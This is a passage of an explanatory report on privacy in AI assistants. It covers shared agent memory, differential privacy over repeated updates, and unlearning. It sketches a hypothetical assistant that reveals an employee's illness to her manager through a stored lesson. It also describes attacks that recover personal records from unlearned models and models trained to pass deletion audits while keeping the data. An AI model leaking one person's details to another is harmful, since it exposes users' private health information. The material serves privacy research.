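The tests used simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for what to do in that situation. In one condition, it also received the correct solution whenever it failed. With these corrections, the open model Mistral Large succeeded in 17.0% of attempts, compared with 6.4% without memory. When it instead read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 28.9%. The rules help because they carry over to other conversations, but a customer's details could spread the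 same way.

The agent's instructions offer some protection by forbidding customer-specific facts such as names and account numbers, and requiring placeholders for a customer's name, income and ID numbers. But they also require the rule to describe the customer's situation as it appeared in the conversation, and to copy word for word the details that affect the decision, which can include amounts, reasons and, in some cases, timestamps. When the agent has the correct solution, the software does not save a rule that leaves out the details it classifies as critical.

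Suppose the user's employer runs a staff assistant with similar instructions, and she asks it how to reduce her hours without telling her manager about her multiple sclerosis. The assistant might save this lesson: "When an employee with multiple sclerosis wants shorter hours without informing their manager, use the confidential form." The lesson doesn't name her, but if her manager later asks how to handle a request for shorter hours, the search could retrieve it and the assistant could mention it. In a small team, he might realize who it describes.

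Neither Tablan and colleagues nor Jayaram and colleagues report testing how often lessons reveal one person's details to another, so the size of this risk is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the attacks on agents whose users share a store of past requests. In those attacks, ordinary accounts were enough to recover other people's requests. Lessons, like summaries, are more likely to omit a name or number than a relevant illness.

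In IBM's published example from watsonx Orchestrate, the assistant failed to submit one employee's expense claim properly because the receipt was in an unsupported image format. It learned to convert such files first, and later applied the lesson to a colleague's claim. The example is harmless because the lesson didn't require any personal information about the first employee.

A store could limit the risk by sharing only lessons that several people's conversations support. IBM's software already counts how many separate lessons it merged into each guideline, which helps estimate how much benefit such a rule would lose. On a benchmark of simulated office and household apps, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without guidelines, 89.3% with all 191, and 85.7% without the 144 that rested on a single lesson. The rule would have kept more than half of the benefit, though the difference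 between the two sets of guidelines is only about six tasks, close to what the researchers treat as noise. The software counts lessons rather than people, so an operator would also have to check that the lessons behind a guideline didn't all come from the same employee.

Deletion requires a record of which chats each lesson came from. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of their software silently dropped some of these records when it merged lessons. If an operator loses the record, it can't easily find the lesson about shorter hours when the user deletes her chat.

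Spark can also divide its memory into isolated domains with separate access rules. Giving each company its own domain should keep its lessons from reaching other companies, but the user and her manager would still share a domain.

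## What differential privacy guarantees over repeated updates

Comparing two versions of a model can expose what an update added, and a provider can't test every possible comparison in advance. Differential privacy (DP) removes the need for such tests by adding random noise during training, which provably limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the resulting model, whatever method they use. For the user who mentioned her multiple sclerosis in an email chat, the strength of this guarantee depends on what the provider counts as a single record and how many updates use that record.

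### The definition

Suppose researchers survey a company's staff about chronic illness and ask each person to give the true answer with 75% probability and the false answer otherwise. A "yes" from one employee is then only weak evidence that she is ill, because healthy employees also say yes a quarter of the time. The researchers can still estimate how many people are ill, since they know the error rate. Whatever an employee answers, she is at most three times as likely to give that answer if she is ill as if she is not.

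DP applies the same idea to any computation on a dataset, including training. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, define it with two neighbouring datasets: D, and a copy D′ in which one record is blank. Let A be a training method that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

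Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, blanking one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so epsilon is about 1.1, and δ is 0. A model trained with a small epsilon already resembles one that never used the record, which is roughly what a person who asks for deletion wants.

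The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain every model that would lead an attacker to say "her chat was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With an epsilon of 1.1, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of absent records as present can correctly identify at most about 0.3% of present ones. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset.

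Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning about people in general. If thousands of chats show that people with multiple sclerosis often ask for hikes with frequent rests, the model may guess that a user who asks for one has the disease. It could make the same guess if she had never used the product before.

### How training meets the definition

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows.

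1. Take a batch of records.
2. For each record, calculate its gradient g, which describes how the weights should change to fit that record better.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖). However unusual the user's email is, it can't push the weights by more than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of zC. The number z is the noise multiplier.
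5. Update the weights with the noisy average.
6. Add the privacy loss from this step to a running account, and stop when the account reaches its limit.

If z is 10, the noise is ten times as large as the maximum contribution from one record, which hides that record well. But if 100,000 records each contribute the maximum in the same direction, their total is 10,000 times as large as the noise, so the model can still learn what they have in common.

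Epsilon is awkward for the accounting in step 6, because simply adding up the epsilons of many steps greatly overstates the loss. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a more convenient measure called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the result with and without one record. Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α above 1 and with P and Q in either order,

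(1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P(s)^α Q(s)^(1−α) ≤ ρα, summed over the possible results s.

For a single noisy sum, ρ is 1/(2z²), so a noise multiplier of 10 gives a ρ of 0.005. The values of ρ for successive releases add up, and one formula converts the total into an epsilon for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Bun and Steinke also show that anything computed from a released model without using the data again adds no further privacy loss. A provider can therefore build next week's model on this week's without adding to the user's privacy loss, as long as next week's training doesn't include her data.

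### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects whatever differs between D and D′, called the unit of privacy. This unit could be a token, a text sequence, a chat or everything a person ever typed. Two providers that advertise the same epsilon can offer very different protection if they use different units.

Suppose the unit of privacy is one chat, with a ρ of 0.005, and a user has 100 chats in the training data. To hide her presence, the guarantee has to cover two datasets that differ in all 100 chats. Bun and Steinke show that for k records, ρ rises to k²ρ. The increase is quadratic because her chats can all push the weights in the same direction, up to 100C in total, while the noise stays the same. For the user, ρ is 50 and epsilon is about 103 (taking δ as 10⁻⁶). The provider could truthfully advertise an epsilon of 0.53 per chat, even though an epsilon of 103 gives her no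 meaningful protection.

The remedy is to combine all of a person's chats into one contribution and clip it. Someone with 1,000 chats then has no more influence than someone with three, so the provider learns less from its heaviest users' data. Neither grouping chats by account nor opting out covers what a friend types about the user.

### A year of weekly updates

Suppose a provider updates its model every week for a year and treats everything a person contributes to one update as a single record. It uses a ρ of 0.005 per update and a δ of 10⁻⁶. The last two columns show the largest share of members an attacker could identify while mistaking 0.1% of non-members for members.

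| When updates use the person's data | Total ρ | Epsilon | Limit from epsilon | Exact limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one week only | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| In all 52 weeks | 0.26 | 4.05 | 5.7% | 0.89% |

Over all 52 weeks, epsilon is 0.26 + 2√(0.26 × 13.8) ≈ 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 57. Adding up the 52 weekly epsilons of 0.53 would have given an epsilon of nearly 28.

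The last column comes from treating privacy as a statistical test, in which the attacker tries to tell D from D′. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the exact trade-off between the two error rates when the noise is Gaussian. It implies that

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For training methods that satisfy zCDP with some other kind of noise, the best conversion in their paper turns the full year's total ρ into a limit of about 1.5%. So the limit from epsilon is true but loose, and an epsilon of 4 is less alarming than a factor of 57 suggests.

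The row that applies to the user depends on which chats the provider uses in each update and how often she chats. If each update trains only on that week's chats, her single email chat from March counts once, however many updates follow. If the provider instead retrains every week on everything it has collected, the March chat is used in every later update, and her privacy loss keeps growing even if she never opens the product again. Someone who chats every week also faces the larger total, even when the provider trains only on new chats.

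Total privacy loss can grow without limit as the same data is reused. After about 140 weekly uses, the upper bound that epsilon gives on an attacker's true-positive rate, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. The exact bound for Gaussian noise is about 2.8% at that point and 21% after ten years.

If the provider deleted chats from the log after eight weeks, each chat could contribute to at most eight updates, which would cap its privacy loss at an epsilon of about 1.5. That protects people who stop using the product. For people who keep chatting, the provider also has to limit how many updates each person can contribute to, or eventually stop updating the model.

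### Running totals and the tree method

Under continual release, the definition of differential privacy applies to the whole sequence of outputs, because a separate guarantee for each update isn't enough if an attacker can collect them all. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2010, and Hubert Chan and colleagues in 2011, found an efficient way to publish a running total under this stricter definition.

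Suppose a provider publishes the total number of users who have reported a side effect, updated every week for a year. A report from week 1 is included in all 52 totals, so publishing each with its own noise exposes that report 52 times. The tree method instead adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 weeks. Each report falls into one block of each size, so it counts toward 7 noisy sums. To publish the total for week 52, the provider adds the noisy sums for weeks 1–32, 33–48 and 49–52.

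The tree's advantage is modest over one year and large over many. Suppose one report can add at most C, and the provider allows a total ρ of 0.26 per report. Separate noise on 52 weekly running totals would need a standard deviation of 10C, which the tree reduces to about 8C at worst. With daily totals for ten years, the standard deviation is about 84C with separate noise and 17C with the tree.

A model's current weights are also a running total, made up of its starting weights plus all the updates so far. Kairouz and colleagues used this to design DP-FTRL, which adds tree-based noise to the sum of the gradients. Unlike DP-SGD, it doesn't rely on choosing batches at random. Random batches make DP-SGD's guarantee much stronger because an attacker can't be sure which steps used a record. But when training on users' phones, a company can't choose phones at random if many are switched off or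 out of battery.

The tree's advantage shrinks when training reuses the same data. Kairouz and colleagues had to correct their published proof, which overlooked that a person whose data is used several times can affect several blocks, and can count more than once within a block. A provider that retrains on a cumulative log has the same problem, because each run reuses the earlier data.

### Whether updates can continue forever

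In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a mathematical model, a program can keep learning from an endless stream of text with a fixed total epsilon. The model treats a language as an infinite set of strings. The program sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. The result holds for any countable collection of candidate languages and any epsilon above zero.

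Their program stays within its budget by consulting the data ever more rarely and with ever more noise. The k-th check comes at step k⁶ and uses up ε₀/k² of the budget. The total is

ε₀(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = ε₀ · π²/6,

which stays finite forever. If one example arrived every minute, the tenth check would come after about two years and the twentieth after about 122 years.

This proves that endless private learning is possible in principle, but it is far from a practical method for updating a chatbot. The program can take a very long time to succeed. For some finite collections of k languages, private generation needs a number of examples proportional to k/ε, while a program without privacy can succeed with one. The guarantee also covers only a single example in the stream, so it gives much weaker protection to a person who contributes every day.

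The same method would work for weekly updates. If the provider set ρ to 0.005/n² in week n, the total would never exceed about 0.008. But by week 52, the noise would have to be 520 times as large as one person's biggest contribution. The model would learn less and less from new chats, so there would be much less reason to update it.

### Phone keyboards

The best evidence that differential privacy (DP) works in an everyday product comes from phone keyboards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained more than 20 models for Google's keyboard with DP-FTRL. Each phone trained the model on its owner's typing and sent back only the changes. The guarantee applied to each device, so it covered everything a phone contributed to one model.

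To limit how often each phone contributed, a timer made it wait two to six days before rejoining the training. For the Spanish model, lengthening the timer was the main reason ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. Google also decided that every future neural language model for the keyboard must have a DP guarantee.

Speakers of less common language varieties got weaker privacy protection because fewer phones were available, so each one had to take part in training more often. The European Portuguese model drew on about 830,000 devices and had a ρ of 1.86, while the Brazilian Portuguese model drew on about 16.6 million and had a ρ of 0.45.

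Each of these figures covers one model, and a phone may help train several. A German phone that contributed to both the next-word model (0.48) and the model that ranks candidate words (0.89) would have a total ρ of 1.37. Retraining either model on text typed on that phone would increase the total.

Google has since strengthened the guarantee. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted typing data to sealed servers, which can spread each phone's contributions evenly over training. For an English model, this cut the maximum number of contributions per phone from eight to three. The system also replaces the tree with a more efficient pattern of noise, which *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) recommends. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model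 with a ρ of 0.215 did as well on typing speed as the existing model, which had a ρ of 0.641. At a δ of 10⁻⁶, the lower ρ reduces epsilon from about 6.6 to 3.7.

The new system also makes data expire, because the decryption keys stop working after a set time, such as 30 days. Google enforces this limit only on a "best-effort basis", so it is a weaker assurance than the proof.

Microsoft has used DP to train its SwiftKey keyboard on recent typing, after privacy rules had limited training to data from 2018 or earlier. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of 14 and describes the protection as applying to users. But some users had typed about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. Microsoft picked sentences at random for each batch, with at most one per user. At the paper's batch sizes, the heaviest typists would appear in nearly all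 of the 28,000 batches and the lightest in roughly 60 to 130. Unless the epsilon calculation accounts for this difference, 14 would understate the heaviest typists' risk.

### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

Keyboard models are tiny compared with chatbots. Google's new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

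VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are shorter than many chats. In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but generally learns one that appears in many. They recommend protecting whole users when it is clear whose data is whose, as it is with chat accounts.

The guarantee weakens quickly for anyone whose data spans more than one sequence. Under the standard rule for groups of records, it guarantees nothing at around a dozen sequences. Even a single document can count as more than one record, because the training data repeated some documents up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

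Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples and found no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, because the guarantee is weakest for repeated text. Given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size. These results are consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover repeated text. A user who mentions the same illness in many chats could face a similar risk, although her wording would vary more than these passages did.

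DP also made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 39.8%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

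Models trained with DP may also make up more facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims when it was trained without DP, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 brought no improvement. Models trained with DP learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. DP should keep rare facts such as a private diagnosis from being learned, but the models often invented something in place of the facts they hadn't learned.

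| Model | Size | Guarantee | Unit | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, English (2026) | Up to 10 million parameters | ρ = 0.215 | Device | No clear change in typing speed |
| SwiftKey (2025) | About 6 megabytes | ε = 14 | User, with the caveat above | Next-word accuracy of 17.2% instead of 17.3% |
| VaultGemma (2025) | 1 billion parameters | ε ≤ 2 | 1,024 tokens | TriviaQA score of 11.2% instead of 39.8% |
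| GPT-J, fine-tuned (2026) | 6 billion parameters | ε = 8 | 512 tokens | 31.6% of claims supported instead of 37.7% |

The two keyboards lost little because they have a narrow task and millions of contributors. A company fine-tuning an assistant on the chats of 200 employees has neither advantage.

### Budgets for single tokens

Some researchers try to limit the loss of accuracy by focusing protection on sensitive words. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeCL, a continual learning method that gives each token its own epsilon between 1 and 10 and adds more noise to tokens it scores as sensitive.

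The neighbouring datasets here are two texts that differ in one token. In the user's email, the guarantee might hide the word "sclerosis" but leave "multiple", "neurologist" and the name of her medicine visible, so an attacker could easily work out the missing word. To hide the diagnosis, the guarantee would have to cover every token that hints at it, and the privacy losses would add up.

The method doesn't fully protect single tokens either. It adds no noise to stop words (common words such as "the"). Standard lists of these often include both "not" and "now", so the difference between "it is not multiple sclerosis" and "it is now multiple sclerosis" could enter training without any noise. The sensitivity scores also come from the private text, so the amount of noise can reveal something about the word it is supposed to hide.

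PeCL averaged 53.5% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 48.6% for the best competing method that used DP-SGD. But that method had an epsilon of 1 throughout and protected whole training examples. PeCL offered less privacy, so its higher score is weak evidence of a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

### Why DP can't hide a user's memory from her own assistant

An assistant that remembers the user's multiple sclerosis should plan a different hike from one that doesn't. Differential privacy would require the two plans to be nearly the same. Suppose an assistant without the memory books a lodge without stairs 10% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.53, the memory could raise that to at most 17%. Raising it to 90% would take an epsilon of at least 2.2 for that one decision, and every further decision that used the memory would add to the total epsilon.

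*ScoreShield* (2026) shows the same conflict in experiments that add noise to the similarity scores used in retrieval. Gemma 3 12B answered 55% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and about 46% with no retrieval. With DP at an epsilon of 1 or 10, its accuracy was only 39% to 40%, worse than with no retrieval. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at an epsilon of 100, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

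The user told her assistant about her illness herself, so the protection she needs is from other people, and DP can provide that in a model she shares with them. SwiftKey trains a shared model with DP and uses a separate personal model to learn each user's vocabulary. In a live test, the personal model soon outweighed improvements to the shared one. A chatbot could likewise keep the diagnosis in the user's own memory store, behind access controls, and use DP to limit what her manager could learn about her from the shared weights.

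## Whether unlearning can remove a person's data from a model

Differential privacy protects people only if the provider builds it in before training. Suppose a provider trained a model on the user's email chat without differential privacy, and she now asks the provider to erase her data. The provider can delete the stored chat and her memory entries, although all five products that Jarin and colleagues audited leaked something after deletion. Erasing what the model learned from the chat is much harder. Unlearning is meant to do this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

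### What regulators require

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent that a company relied on or show that it used their data unlawfully. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, gives an example close to the user's case, in which a company learns that it holds somebody's sensitive data, such as health information, with no legal exception to justify it.

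In CNIL's view, the right covers the training data, and also the model unless it counts as anonymous. But a company doesn't have to retrain a model whenever somebody asks. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm of disclosing it against the cost of the remedy. It considers retraining very expensive and filters imperfect. It also recommends that companies tell people whether they applied a request to the training data or to the model. That would help users, because a company that says "we have deleted your data" may have deleted it only from the training data.

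The user may struggle to show that the model retained anything. CNIL suggests that a developer could ask her for prompts that make the model reveal her data, but she probably doesn't know any, and a prompt that fails is only weak evidence that the model didn't retain her data. If the developer still has the training data, CNIL recommends confirming that her data was used in training and that the model may have stored it.

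The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar position. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* says that a company that erases someone's training data doesn't have to erase the models built from it unless they contain the data or someone could infer the data from them. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* adds that people's rights extend to user queries and data from human feedback, so they also cover a conversation a user submitted by clicking thumbs-up.

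Regulators have stronger powers when a company trained a model unlawfully. The EDPB (2024), the board of EU regulators, says regulators can order the company to erase part of its dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate.

US law varies by state. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, with some exceptions. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, but the amendment doesn't explain how to remove that information from a model's weights. California's deletion platform, DROP, sends requests to data brokers, so it wouldn't reach a chatbot company that the user deals with directly. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition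 algorithms it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

These rules depend on companies finding some practical remedy. When the ICO consulted on the question in 2024, AI developers argued that retraining was impractical and recommended filters instead. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that respondents provided no "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical measures, and that their comments on unlearning were mostly about theory.

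### What would count as removal

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, state the usual goal, which is to make the model behave like one that the developer retrained without the data. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, A the training method and U the unlearning method. Training involves some randomness, so the comparison is between probabilities. Unlearning succeeds at level (ε, δ) if, for every set S of possible models,

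Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the removal is exact.

This has the same form as the definition of differential privacy, and it rules out errors in both directions. Suppose a retrained model would give "multiple sclerosis" a 1% probability after the user's name and "was diagnosed with". An unlearned model that gives it 9% still reflects her chat. So does one that gives it 0.000001%, because a model would assign it such a low probability only if someone had trained it to avoid the right answer.

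The user is asking the model to forget their own data, not what multiple sclerosis is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, such as how to make a weapon. An erasure request calls for untraining, but researchers developed and tested many of the methods on concepts.

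The provider also has to decide which data to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that an incomplete request leaves memorized data behind, which could happen if the user names her email chat but forgets a later one about her medicine. But in the paper's experiments, most of the damage to the model's other abilities came from making it forget material it had never seen. A provider that unlearns every chat on the user's account, including those it never trained on, could make the model worse for everyone without protecting her any better.

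### Retraining all or part of a model

The most reliable method is to delete the chat and train a new model from scratch. This satisfies the definition exactly, but repeating the full training run for each request would be far too expensive.

A scheme called SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining. The provider splits the data in advance into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by vote. Suppose the provider has 10 million chats in 20 equal shards. The user's chat can have influenced only one of the 20 models, so the provider deletes the chat and retrains that model on the other 499,999 in its shard. This takes at most one twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the computation further, because retraining can start from the last copy made before the model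 used the chat.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If k requests fall on shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 · (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

Twenty deletion requests would affect about 13 shards, and 100 would affect nearly all of them. Deleting one person's 100 chats could also affect nearly all the shards if the provider had spread the chats across them, so the provider should keep each person's chats in a single shard.

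SISA suits small classifiers much better than chatbots, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and the provider has to run all 20 to produce an answer. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact schemes like this don't scale to LLM training. A provider could still use the idea for post-training. It could train a shared model without any user chats, then train a separate adapter for each shard and retrain just one adapter after a deletion request. It would lose whatever quality comes from learning from all the chats together.

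### Changing the weights without retraining

Because exact removal takes so much computation, most research concerns approximate methods, which make adjustments to the existing model intended to bring it close to one retrained without the person's data.

The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss on a text, so this method raises it:

θ ← θ + η · ∇L(θ; F),

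where L is the loss on the data to forget and η sets the size of each step. The loss has no upper limit, so if the process runs too long the model can start producing nonsense. Developers therefore usually train on some retained data at the same time to preserve the model's other abilities.

Preference-style methods treat the unwanted answer as one that people rejected. In negative preference optimization (NPO), let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. In the simplest version, training reduces

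2 · log(1 + r).

The push against the answer is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start. The push begins at full strength, when r is 1, and falls to about 2% of that once the answer is 100 times less likely, so training is much less likely to wreck the model. A related method trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know".

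Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a word. RMU, the best known, pushes these numbers in an arbitrary direction when the model reads text related to the unwanted material, and is meant to leave them unchanged for other text.

None of these methods is designed to approximate the retrained model directly. Luong and Chen try to do this with SHIFT, which moves the weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, briefly trains on the retained data again, and uses the resulting change to estimate the weights that full retraining would produce. On TOFU, a standard benchmark, its results were on average 3.7 times closer to a retrained model than those of the next-best method. SHIFT could suit a provider that trained on chats only during post-training and kept the earlier weights. It would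 help much less if the chats had been used in the first large training run.

### How removed facts come back

TOFU, a benchmark introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about invented authors, makes it forget some of them, and compares the result with a model never trained on those authors. MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and books, and tests for membership inference as well as verbatim copying. These benchmarks gave researchers common tests, but a model can pass many of their measures by not outputting information it still stores.

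Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with personal records in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. The models learned every answer word for word, and the researchers then used five methods to make them forget some of the records.

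After one version of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about the unlearned postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then supplied the start of the answer and chose the least likely letter or digit at each step. This recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. Gradient ascent had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking, where they were as easy to identify as they would have been at the top. The same method revealed nothing about the postcodes when used on a model retrained without the records.

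The 97% figure is rough, because the postcode test covered only five people and the score counts matching characters rather than whole postcodes. But random guessing would match only about 7% of characters. Someone with the model's weights might look for a user's diagnosis in the same way, by checking a list of diseases for one to which the model assigns an unusually low probability for that user.

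Training the model to say "I don't know" hid the records without removing them. The model gave the right blood type in only 15% of cases, but in 90% when the researchers made it choose among the eight possible types. The model trained with NPO resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search of its likely answers still got closer to the true postcodes than the same number of random guesses.

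Further training can also bring facts back. Song and colleagues audited 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors by one of eight methods. When a model's answer didn't name an author, they first checked whether part of the name was among the ten words its internal representations pointed to most strongly. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a retrained model. On a scale where 0 matches the retrained model and 1 the original, the median was 0.69. NPO did best, with a median of 0.

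The researchers then fine-tuned some of the models on facts about a few of the forgotten authors and asked about the others. The results depended heavily on how somebody had configured the method:

| Method | Facts that returned where removal was shallow | Facts that returned where removal was deep |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 80.0% | 2.5% |
| RMU | 69.5% | 0.0% |

A separate test of the models' internal workings distinguished shallow removals from deep ones. The deep ones are encouraging because they show that approximate removal can survive this attack. But a provider would need to know which kind it had achieved for a particular person. The audit by Song and colleagues predicted fairly well how quickly a model as a whole would recover, but it was close to chance at predicting which facts would return, so a provider couldn't use it to assure the user that her diagnosis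 was gone.

The audit also stopped working when the researchers trained models to pass it. The models' audit scores improved from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better), but the share of facts that returned rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The training had apparently made the facts harder for the audit to detect without removing them.

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten content even when the new training data isn't about the forgotten people. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover this content when fine-tuned on harmless data, and attributed the effect to similarities in sentence structure between the new data and the forgotten content. A business that customizes a model could therefore restore old records by accident.

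Some relearning tests are weaker evidence about privacy than they seem. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that scored better than seven others when Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers, but reports that the method performs worse under relearning. That attack fine-tuned the model on the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and an attacker who already has those facts doesn't need to recover them. The attack shows that the model still held something, but not that somebody could learn facts they didn't already have, which the experiment by Song and colleagues does show.

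Compression can undo unlearning too. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.312 to 0.308, rounding both to 0.31 erases the change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls this one of the easiest attacks, since it needs no special prompts or training. The danger seems to vary with the data, because Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little from the personal records they tested.

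### Whether any method has held up on a large model

Several newer methods resist at least one of these attacks. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* kept memorization of MUSE's news and books low after compression to 4 bits per weight. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Changing weaker patterns instead made recovery harder. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), JensUn++ removed four topics in turn from three models, and the topics did not return after harmless fine-tuning.

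The *Sleeping Secrets* attack recovers faded email addresses by fine-tuning a model on its own guesses. Li and colleagues found that this attack, too, worked much less well on their small models after NPO had deliberately removed the addresses.

The broadest positive result comes from *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Its method handled hundreds of deletion requests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It resisted relearning and compression better than competing methods, though some of the deleted data may still be recoverable.

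Ataee and Triantafillou tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but measured side effects and didn't try to recover data. They compared 12 methods by how much each changed the weights' sensitivity to three kinds of text: the material to forget, closely related material to keep, and general text. In a test of hazardous knowledge on an 8-billion-parameter model, three methods barely changed its sensitivity to the target material. Another method, RMU, changed it by 7.05%, but also changed sensitivity to the related material by 6.04% and made the model roughly 100 times worse at predicting that material by a standard measure. An attempt to remove one patient's data could similarly damage what the model knows about her disease.

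Some unlearning methods have survived particular attacks on small and medium-sized models, but these studies don't show that any method reliably removes a person's data from a model as large as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders can't run the strongest tests on those models because the tests require access to the weights. The tests also require a comparison copy retrained without the person's data, and unlearning is supposed to make that retraining unnecessary.

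### Evidence that a deletion happened

Even if a provider succeeded, the user would have to take its word for it. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring how far the model has moved away from the deleted text. For an answer with n tokens, the measure is

G = (1/n) · Σ [log p_original(token) − log p_unlearned(token)].

If G is large for the user's data and close to 0 for everyone else's, the provider has some evidence that it acted on her request. None of the 11 methods in the study did all four of these things: forget the data, keep the model's other abilities, avoid leaking which data it had removed, and produce this evidence. NPO, for instance, failed only to keep the model's other abilities.

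Tiwary and colleagues then trained models to produce the evidence, aiming for a G of at least 6, which makes each token of the deleted answer about 400 times less likely than before, on average. A model retrained without the data would rarely behave that way, so the evidence shows that the provider did something to the data, but not that the data's influence has gone. The final system hides the unnatural gap from outsiders by drafting its answers with the original model and rejecting drafts that resemble the deleted data. The provider therefore continues to run a model trained on the user's chat. The system may protect her from other users, but it is closer to filtering than to erasure.

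### When requests never stop

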